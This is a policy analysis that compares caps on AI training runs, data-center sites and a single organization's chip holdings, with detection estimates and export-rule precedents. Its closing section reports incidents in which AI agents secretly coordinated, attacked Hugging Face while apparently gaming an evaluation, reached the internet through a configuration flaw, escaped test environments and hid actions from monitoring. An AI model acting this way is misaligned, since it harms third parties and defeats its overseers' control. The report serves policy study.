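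Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting chips exist could leave other countries little time to react. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give those countries a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues prefer to keep current AI services available and rely on monitoring and enforcement. A cap on site size would fall between these options, since the chips would still exist but would not be ready for a very large training run.

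Their treaty, however, moves chips into fewer, larger sites. This gives inspectors fewer places to cover and makes it easier for other governments to disable the chips if a country breaks the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten see the same advantage, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Large sites make secret cheating easier to catch and open cheating easier to stop by force, but they lose the delay that small sites impose on a government that cheats openly. I expect these goals to conflict in any real negotiation, since the same chips can't be both spread out and concentrated.

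### Which sites outsiders can find

Any cap on facilities depends on someone finding the illegal ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most facilities above about 10 megawatts, the power draw of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is hiding them. Below that size, detection quickly gets much harder.

Cooling equipment is the main clue to a large AI facility. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but gives off as much heat as a far larger building, so it needs cooling towers or big water-cooled machinery. Only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of those above that size, so a small building with a row of towers stands out in a satellite image. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips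 fit in a 12-meter container.

Electricity records also make large facilities easier to find than small ones. One estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which is a manageable list even after adding smelters, cryptocurrency mines and other steady users. A site with about 100 H100s needs only about 100 kilowatts, and the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of comparable size. An owner who generates power on site avoids these records.

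Sales records can show who owns chips without showing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organization, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located the facilities for only 15% of them. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for and treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

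The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain because it rests on a single open-source analysis. In that analysis, a program for recognizing data centers found every site above 10 megawatts. Only four sites were smaller, and the program missed all of them. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but deliberate concealment could hide larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. They do not account for legal and political obstacles to a search.

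A hidden site just under 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, but little more than a day to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24. A container with 100 chips could reach MIRI's ceiling in four months. Satellites can therefore do much to enforce a high ceiling, while enforcing a low one depends on sales records, police investigations and informants. Scher and colleagues consider sites of 10,000 chips relatively easy to find, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. For small sites, they rely on governments to require reports, question data center technicians and investigate smuggling at home, and on international inspectors to check that governments do so.

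Satellites could detect violations of a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s per site, because any site above the limit would be larger than those that are hard to detect. The cap would be a drastic change for the industry. The largest AI data centers have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, at least ten times the limit, and a developer needs a site of about that size to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP there in under four months.

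American politicians have also proposed regulating AI at the level of the data center. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on data center construction, though its main purpose is not to prevent dangerous training runs. A halt to construction would do little about runs at existing sites. A site with 100,000 H100s could still reach 10^27 FLOP in four months.

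A cap on each site also does not limit the number of sites. The organization with a million H100s could divide them among 100 buildings of 10,000 chips and comply with a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, each building would take about 289 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Together they would complete about 126 of these runs a year, the same as if all the chips were in one place.

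## The case for capping what one organization holds

Under a per-entity cap, the regulator would add up every AI chip an organization owned or controlled, whatever the chips were doing, and compare that total, the organization's *compute stock*, with a legal maximum. A million H100s would count the same in one building or in a hundred. The argument for limiting compute stock starts from what someone could do with a very large number of chips running ordinary, legal models, so it doesn't depend on any single model being dangerous.

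### What a large stock can do

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a developer's compute determines how many copies of a model it can run, as well as how capable a model it can train. A language model uses about two operations per parameter to produce each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If an H100 chip runs this model at 10% utilization, or 10^14 FLOP/s, it can produce about 500 tokens a second, enough for ten copies that each write 50 tokens a second. The owner of a million H100s could then run about ten million copies at once, while a rival with 10,000 could run about 100,000.

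Ten copies per chip is only an illustration, and a much larger model might need several chips for one copy. But if both owners run the same model equally well, the first has a hundred times as many copies as the second, however many chips each copy needs. If the copies can do paid work such as programming, that is like having a hundred times the staff. The first owner could also move all of them to a new task within hours, and would not face the resignations and refusals that limit what an employer can make people do.

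The same stock of chips determines how fast an organization can do AI research. Researchers test new methods by training many small models, and an organization with a million chips could train a hundred times as many as one with 10,000. If AI systems take over part of the research, the larger organization can also run more of them to design the experiments. Any improvement it keeps secret lets it get more out of every chip, so its lead could grow without buying more chips. How much the lead would grow is uncertain, because a hundred times as many experiments would probably yield far less than a hundred times as many discoveries.

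Large owners can also deny computing power to others. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, stopped hosting the social media site Parler. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* treats this as evidence that cloud companies can cut off harmful services, but they could cut off a competitor in the same way. AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) argues that concentration gives cloud companies a reason to protect their dominant position. It also cites a report by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that some companies had spent more than 80% of their capital on compute. Such a company would have trouble surviving a large price increase or the loss of its supplier.

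*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law-review article, makes a broader version of this argument. The many new AI applications depend on technologies that a few large companies control. The article warns that this can distort markets and concentrate private power. A cap on holdings would limit the concentration directly, without waiting for a company to abuse its position.

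### An amount or a share

A law could cap each organization's holdings at a million H100-equivalents or at 5% of the world's total. Today these limits would be close together. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and 5% of that is about a million, ignoring differences in the chips' speed. If the total grew tenfold, the share cap would allow about ten million chips, while the fixed cap would still allow one million, or about 0.5% of the total.

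Dominance is relative, so a cap set as a share of the world's chips suits the worry about concentrated power better than a fixed number does. An organization with 5% of the chips has about the same weight against its rivals whether the world has 20 million or 200 million. But a training run of a given size needs the same hardware no matter what anyone else owns, so only a cap set as a fixed number could prevent such a run.

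A share cap also guarantees a minimum number of owners. If nobody may hold more than 5%, there must be at least 20. But each owner's limit depends on how many chips the others hold. Suppose a company holds a million of the 20.2 million chips, just under its limit of 1.01 million. If other companies retire a million old chips, the limit falls to 960,000, and the company is over it even though it bought nothing. A sensible law would probably block new purchases by the company instead of forcing it to sell.

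New purchases raise the total too. If a company holds *s* chips out of a world total of *T*, and the cap is a fraction *c*, the most it can add while everyone else's holdings stay the same is

(c × T − s) ÷ (1 − c).

With a cap of 10%, the company with a million chips could buy about 1.13 million more.

US export law contains a relative limit of this kind, though it applies to sales, not holdings. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires a seller seeking a license to export certain AI chips to China to limit its shipments of that product to China and Macau to no more than 50% of what it ships for use in the United States. A seller that ships a million chips to American customers can send up to half a million to China and Macau, and the allowance grows with its American sales.

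To enforce a share cap, a regulator has to know how many chips an organization holds and how many exist worldwide. The 15.7 million chips that Epoch traced to their owners are 78% of the world total. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and owners nobody has identified. These data are good enough to find most companies with 10% of the world's chips, since even the largest hidden cluster would probably hold no more than about 5%. They would not reveal an organization with a few thousand chips. A regulator that could demand sales records would know more than Epoch, which could not.

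The law also has to define what it means to hold a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* notes that different companies may own a data center, guard it, own the chips inside, manage their digital security and use them. A cap on ownership would count a rented chip against the cloud company, while a cap on use would count it against the customer. The choice depends on which kind of power lawmakers want to limit, since the customer decides what the copies of the model do but the owner can refuse to renew the lease. A cap on control would try to count the chip against whoever has the final say over it, which is closest to the concern behind the cap but hardest to prove.

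### Few explicit proposals

Explicit proposals for a general cap on one organization's total compute are rare. The clearest limit on ownership appears in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It suggests making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight H100s without monitoring. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would affect few people. According to the page, the limit would hamper some interesting projects, but setting it too high would kill everyone.

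This proposal's limit applies to the owner, but its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, and it covers only unmonitored chips. Like MIRI's treaty, it would not stop a company from accumulating millions of chips if they were under inspection.

Of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two include caps on chip production, which limit how many chips the world has but could still leave one buyer with most of them. The comparison lists no limit on a single owner's total, although it covers only measures for enforcing an agreement and may omit some of the rules themselves. Sastry and colleagues discuss redistributing AI development within and between countries, but they treat this as a question of who should receive computing power. A government can give chips to universities or poorer countries without setting a maximum for anyone else.

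Proposals are probably scarce because the people who might make them have other tools. People who fear a catastrophe from training can seek more direct limits on runs and clusters. People who fear corporate power usually turn to competition law, which acts mainly against mergers and abusive conduct. In the United States, a company doesn't violate competition law merely by being large.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

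The nearest legal precedent was an export control, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions and allowances for different buyers.

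The US AI diffusion rule aimed to keep the most important computing power in the United States and among its allies. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the world's AI should run "on American rails" and that adversaries should not be able to abuse it. The rule placed no restrictions on chip sales to 18 close allies. For China and other countries under US arms embargoes, the presumption was that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would refuse a license. The rule's chip allowances mattered most for countries in neither group.

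*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulations in AGORA, an archive of AI policies, sets out four kinds of limit. The table converts them at 15,800 TPP per H100.

| Who faced the limit | Limit | In H100s | What counted toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any eligible buyer without a license | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 | Each year's deliveries to one ultimate parent company |
| A country between the allies and the embargoed states | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | All chips exported under ordinary licenses |
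| An approved "national" firm | 633 million TPP, rising to 5,064 million | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | The firm's installed chips in one country |
| An approved "universal" firm | 50%, 25% and 7% | No fixed amount | The location of the firm's own chips |

The allowance of 1,700 H100s limited how quickly small buyers could purchase chips, not how many they could hold. A buyer could receive 1,700 in December and another 1,700 in January without a license, and it could apply for a license to get more. Within a year, it couldn't avoid the limit by using several sellers, because all deliveries to the same ultimate parent counted together and the buyer had to certify that it had not reached the maximum. It also had to notify BIS when it did. A per-entity cap would need the same kind of record, but the count would not restart every January.

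The allowance for national firms came closest to a true cap on holdings. These firms had headquarters outside the embargoed countries and had met strict security requirements. BIS would count all the covered chips a firm had installed under its authorization, including those from earlier quarters, and compare the total with an allowance that rose on a fixed schedule. A firm could have about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and about 320,000 in 2027. Broken or resold chips no longer counted.

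Even this limit applied separately in each country. A company with authorizations in ten countries could eventually install 3.2 million H100s. The limits on countries did not work as a worldwide cap, because they excluded chips belonging to approved national and universal firms. A government that signed an agreement with the United States could also double its country's allowance to 100,000.

Universal firms had their headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allied countries. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside that group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American firms also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Each percentage is a share of the firm's own chips, not of the market. An American company with a million H100s could place up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could be outside the allied group,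 with at most 70,000 in any one country there. If the company bought another million and kept them at home, all these allowances would double.

The percentages therefore let larger universal firms place more chips abroad. A company that wanted to place 100,000 chips in a country such as India needed at least 1.43 million in total. A smaller competitor with 500,000 chips could place only 35,000 there. The rule restricted accumulation abroad but set no maximum on either company's worldwide holdings, and American companies could keep accumulating chips at home.

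BIS didn't rely on these quantities to prevent dangerous training either. The rule separately prohibited approved firms from training the most advanced closed models outside the allied group without permission. They could fine-tune such a model there only if they used no more than 25% of the operations needed to train the original. A firm with 320,000 H100s could easily have trained an advanced model, so limiting its stock of chips would not have been enough.

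The rule took effect immediately, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025. Shortly before that date, BIS instructed its officials not to enforce it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. In November 2026, BIS released a new rule that formally rescinded the old one, which BIS acknowledged "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The precedent therefore shows how lawyers could draft limits on how much computing power a company holds, but not whether companies would have obeyed them or how often BIS would have caught violations.

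The replacement has narrower targets and counts access to chips as well as ownership. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier will need a license for chips going to any data center that gives companies from China and similar destinations access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, less than half the yearly allowance in the rescinded rule. The threshold is not a fixed cap, because BIS can license access above it. It also doesn't limit American or allied companies' own stocks.

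### Regulating the developer without limiting its size

Other proposals regulate the organization but let it grow. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of individual models. Ball joined the Trump administration's Office of Science and Technology Policy after writing the paper.

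Ball and Ramakrishnan first argue that a model's training compute is hard to define. Developers may use one model to generate training data for another, and a regulator has to decide whether to count that work. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point. A future model might keep learning while customers use it, so its training would never clearly end. Ball and Ramakrishnan also report estimates that post-training had grown to between 10% and 20% of a model's training compute by 2025, up from a typical 1% earlier. A threshold that depends on such questions gives companies an incentive to stay just below it, and gives regulators a reason to investigate every detail of the companies' methods.

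Their second argument is that many risks come from the company as a whole rather than from any single model. A developer may let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures. Two models may also be dangerous only in combination. In one example, a capable model lacks any knowledge of how to make biological weapons, while a much weaker model at the same company has it. A rule that applies to each model separately could allow both.

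Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks, because AI models change constantly and depend on the security and judgment of the company that runs them. American law often regulates a bank as a whole, because a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. By contrast, regulators can approve drugs one at a time, because a drug usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

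As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending test to need fewer revisions than a FLOP threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. The test would also spare small companies the cost of compliance.

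State lawmakers have combined compute thresholds with financial ones. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost at least $100 million. Its successor, SB 53, applies its most demanding duties to developers that have trained a model above the same compute threshold and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Unlike SB 1047's cost test, which applied to a single model, the revenue test counts all of the company's income, including income unrelated to AI.

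None of these tests is a cap. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss duties ranging from publishing information about risks to constant government supervision like that of nuclear plants, without committing to any. A covered company could legally double its spending every year. Such duties might make a powerful company more careful and more transparent, but they wouldn't reduce its advantage over its rivals.

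A spending test can also miss dangerous developers. If nine H100s cost $270,000, or $30,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 33,000 of them. At 40% utilization, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. A developer could stay below the trigger by spreading its purchases over several years, although salaries and electricity would use up some of the money. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that situation.

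### What a cap on holdings means for training

To stop an organization from completing a forbidden run within a year, a per-entity cap has to be below the number of chips that could finish the run in that time. At 40% utilization, that number is about 7,900 H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP, 79 for 10^24 FLOP and 79,000 for 10^27 FLOP. A year is a reasonable period because developers gain little from longer runs while algorithms are improving quickly. Preventing two-year runs would require halving each cap. Like MIRI's 16-chip threshold, the caps would also have to shrink as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a cap of 7,900 would have to fall to about 880 after two years.

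A cap near 79 H100s would reorganize the whole industry, because the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would need about 256,000 separate owners, even counting each chip as a single H100. With ten copies of a model on each chip, a company could run fewer than 800 copies at a time, so no company could run a popular AI service on its own hardware. A cap of 7,900 would still require more than 2,500 owners. A limit on training runs, or on the connections between chips, could stop the same runs while disrupting inference much less.

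Caps meant to prevent dominance would be far higher. The table shows how long different holdings would take to complete one run if every chip worked on it at 40% utilization.

| H100s held | Where the number comes from | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | If Anyone Builds It's limit on unmonitored chips | 10 years | 990 years | 9,900 years |
| 79 | Cap needed to stop 10^24 FLOP in a year | 1 year | 100 years | 1,000 years |
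| 1,700 | One year's license-free deliveries under the AI Diffusion Rule | 17 days | 4.7 years | 47 years |
| 7,900 | Cap needed to stop 10^26 FLOP in a year | 4 days | 1 year | 10 years |
| 320,000 | A national firm's final allowance in one country | 2 hours | 9 days | 90 days |
| 1 million | About 5% of the world's frontier chips | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

A company limited to 5% of the world's chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and one of 10^26 in three days. With a limit of 1%, those runs would take about three and a half hours and two weeks. Few people would call a company with 1% of the world's chips dominant, but within five months it could exceed every run ceiling that MIRI and Aguirre have proposed.

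A high cap could still slow future runs that are much larger than today's, but only if the cap is a fixed amount. With a million H100s, a run of 10^28 FLOP would take more than nine months, and one of 10^29 nearly eight years. Under a cap of 5% of the world's total, an organization could have ten times as many chips once that total had grown tenfold, and the run of 10^29 FLOP would take just over nine months.

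## Whether dangerous capability requires one large run

A ceiling on the size of training runs protects people only if nobody can build a dangerous system while staying under it. Developers might build one by finding more efficient methods, by learning from thousands of small experiments, or by running many copies of a permitted model at once. The more danger these approaches can create, the less the size of any single run matters and the more the number of chips a developer controls does.

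### How long a fixed ceiling lasts

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods, and the law forbids runs above 10^25. The ceiling holds until methods become ten times as efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, that takes

years = 1 ÷ log10(*r*).

Estimates of *r* differ widely. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses a factor of about 3, taken from Ho et al. (2024). Other estimates are about 6, and the highest range from 16 to 60. The table shows what each would mean for a ceiling.

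| Yearly improvement | Time for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^25 | Time for 10^27 FLOP to become 10^24 | What a 10^24 ceiling must fall to after two years to stay as strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 16x | 10 months | 2.5 years | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| 60x | 7 months | 1.7 years | 2.8 × 10^20 |

Today's leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP to train, and MIRI's proposed treaty would cap training runs at 10^24. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, a developer could match today's models within that cap in just over six years. With a sixtyfold annual reduction, this would take less than two years. To keep pace with even a sixteenfold annual reduction, MIRI would have to lower the cap within two years to less than half of 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the proposal currently requires no permission.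 A single H100 at 40% utilization could exceed the new cap in under four months.

These rates describe how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls. They come from a period without caps, and some of the improvement may have depended on experiments that a cap would forbid. Progress also doesn't happen at a steady yearly rate, because one good idea can bring several years' worth of reductions at once.

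A ceiling on training runs is the easiest of the three caps to tighten. A treaty body can divide a number by ten at a meeting, whereas dividing a site's or an owner's limit by ten means moving or giving up nine out of every ten chips. But as the ceiling falls, smaller clusters can break it, so inspectors have to find more of them. A cap set as a share of the world's chips needs no such revision, since better methods help every owner who knows them, but a generous share would not prevent dangerous runs in the first place. Rapid improvement in methods therefore favors a run ceiling over other fixed limits, but it also makes the ceiling likely to fail within a few years unless something slows the research.

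### How much compute research needs

A cap might slow that research by itself, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft treaty, tried to measure how much computing power they need. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two well-documented open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, or in the earlier models they built on. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train all the models in the original paper and, where he could, recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips.

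Most of the examples he highlights needed very little computing power. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Its inventors trained each model on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. FlashAttention, a faster way to perform one of the transformer's main calculations, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of MIRI's ceiling for one run.

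Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations to develop. Several of these rearrange a calculation to get the same answer more efficiently, and researchers can check that they work without training a whole model. Researchers may still need many chips for a short test. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory requirements among chips, took a negligible number of operations, but its developers tested it on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

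Barnett then asked how many of these innovations would have been possible under two kinds of cap on a single researcher or company. His *hardware cap* limits the combined speed of the chips they may own and use. His *FLOP cap* limits the total computation they may do in a given period. One of his examples is a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, about what a single H100 can do in that time at 40% utilization.

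A hardware cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a FLOP cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also expects American export controls on chips to do little to slow it in rival countries, which probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

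A cap on single runs would have ruled out even fewer innovations than Barnett's FLOP cap set at the same level, because Barnett compares his cap with the total for all the models in a paper, and researchers usually train several. Twenty models trained with 10^20 FLOP each use 2 × 10^21 FLOP in total, but no single run exceeds 10^20.

Barnett also did not estimate how much each innovation contributed to progress, so losing half of them might not halve progress. If they all contributed equally and nobody found substitutes for the missing half, a threefold yearly improvement would become about 1.7-fold, and reducing a compute requirement from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would take 4.2 years instead of 2.1. That delay would be useful, but the cap that produced it would limit each company to eight chips.

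Barnett's estimate could be wrong in either direction. Papers often leave out failed experiments, and developers may later spend far more compute checking that a new method works in a large model. His list also omits all post-training innovations and any that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. Research may therefore depend on compute more than his figures show. But researchers under a cap would have good reason to run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner and keep their chips running for longer.

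Research is also becoming more expensive. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the researchers' hardware roughly doubled each year. Both grew faster than chips became cheaper. If these trends continue until 2028, the medians for such innovations will be about 10^24 FLOP and hardware as fast as about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks that caps at those levels might then slow progress. A fixed cap on a company's total compute could therefore hamper research more over time, even while it allows more capable models.

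This evidence favors a per-entity cap over the other two designs, but only if the cap is very low. A company limited to a million chips could have made every innovation on Barnett's list. Even under the limit given on the If Anyone Builds It website, about eight H100s for an unmonitored individual, a private researcher at home could have made about half of them.

### Where developers spend their compute

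The final training run takes a small part of a developer's compute, so a ceiling on runs would not necessarily limit most of what the developer does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on R&D compute with the cost of training the models they released. The figures for OpenAI come from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong.

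| Company | Period of spending | Compute spending on R&D | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, models the companies never released, and other research. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of final runs from the number of operations, the chips' likely utilization and rental prices. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo models, whose cost is uncertain. Without them, its share falls to about 12%, close to those of the other two companies.

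These percentages are shares of spending. The final runs' share of operations is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait for the next run. If OpenAI's final runs had twice the utilization of its other research, 10% of the spending would have bought about 18% of the operations, and more than four-fifths would still have gone to other research.

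Running finished models takes up much of the remaining budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, on top of the $5 billion it spent on research and development. Final training runs would have made up only about 7% of its total compute spending. The estimate relies on figures that OpenAI showed to investors before the year ended, and it leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

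By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's spending leaned more toward research in the first half of 2026, when serving paying customers took up at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill and at least an estimated 66% went to training, research and internal use (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026)). Older industry estimates that inference makes up 80 to 90% of AI workloads are a poor guide to frontier companies. But Anthropic's internal use includes some inference, because its own staff run Claude, so 27% understates how much of its compute goes to running models.

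A run ceiling therefore doesn't restrict most of a developer's computing, provided that the experiments are individually small. But the experiments may not be dangerous without the final run. Developers use them to decide how to train the next large model, and all three companies still paid for final runs, which they probably wouldn't have done if the experiments alone had given them something as good to sell. If the experiments only prepare for the final run, a ceiling on that run makes many of them pointless.

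But knowledge from experiments can remain useful after the run it was meant for. A competitor that learns what worked may be able to copy a model for a fraction of the original cost. A competitor that skipped all of OpenAI's exploration and repeated only its final runs would have needed about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute budget. If imitation is this cheap, lagging companies should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs than leading ones do. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fitted this prediction and Z.ai did not, but three companies, including OpenAI, are too few to settle the question.

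Companies divide their computing power among experiments, final training runs and inference, which is a reason to count a company's whole stock. According to Epoch AI, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's at once. A per-run cap above that size would restrict none of them, while a cap on the stock would limit how many the developer could do at a time.

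### A stronger model from a smaller run

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but it did better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training.

Post-training had usually added only about 1% to a model's compute. Around September 2024, developers found ways to make it much more productive for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the total cost. These numbers are rough, and the saving varies by benchmark.

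A ceiling on training runs set just below the compute actually used for GPT-4.5 would have forbidden that model and allowed GPT-5, the better one. In its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5 was trained on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, that comes to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, most of the best models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. The compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year over that period, but the largest models were not always the strongest. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals.

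Supporters of a run ceiling can point out that OpenAI still had a use for a larger run when it chose a smaller one. Epoch AI thinks the company was short of time, suitable data and compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. It expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once post-training was better understood, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Leading models have since reached roughly 10^27 FLOP, which fits that forecast. New methods reduced the compute needed for a given capability, but developers then used the savings to train still more capable models. As long as they do that, a ceiling will keep their models less capable than they would otherwise be.

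GPT-5 is still stronger evidence for a per-entity cap than for a per-run cap. OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. A regulator who looked only at final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was scaling back, but could have seen the company's growth by counting its chips.

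### Harm while a model is running

In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, a large group of the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation would score them.

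OpenAI was testing these agents and had not released them to customers, so a rule that applied only to public products would have come too late. A limit on the size of training runs would also have offered no protection at that point, because it does not cover inference.

OpenAI responded by slowing its own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety rules class as "Critical". Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

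Another incident led to a broader pause in September. A research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models, along with some inference, while it improved its security. When the pause ended on October 1, after 11 days, the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models" (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

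To test its new defenses, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these problems before resuming training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws in the safeguards it actually uses, but the two groups have not verified the repairs.

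These events are a weaker argument than they may seem for limiting a company's total stock of chips, even though that is the only one of the three caps that counts every chip the company can use for inference. At ten copies of a model per H100, 1,200 agents would need only 120 chips. Even if each agent needed eight chips to itself, the group would need 9,600, less than 1% of a stock of a million. A cap low enough to prevent an attack on this scale would also prevent almost every commercial AI service.

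A per-facility cap would do no better. A speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s per site would allow 9,600 H100s at each one. Slow connections between chips can make training one model across them impractical, but agents can coordinate through short messages. Even if each of the 70,000 messages and files had been a megabyte, a 25-gigabit-per-second link could have carried them all in about 22 seconds. Aguirre's separate limit of 10^20 FLOP/s for a running AI system would also have been too high to restrict the agents, even if a regulator had counted them all as one system.

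The incident is a reason for rules about how a company uses and secures its most capable models, whether or not the company is under a cap. Of the caps, a low enough limit on a single training run might have helped the most, but only if governments had imposed it before anyone trained the models behind these agents.

### How to keep a run ceiling effective

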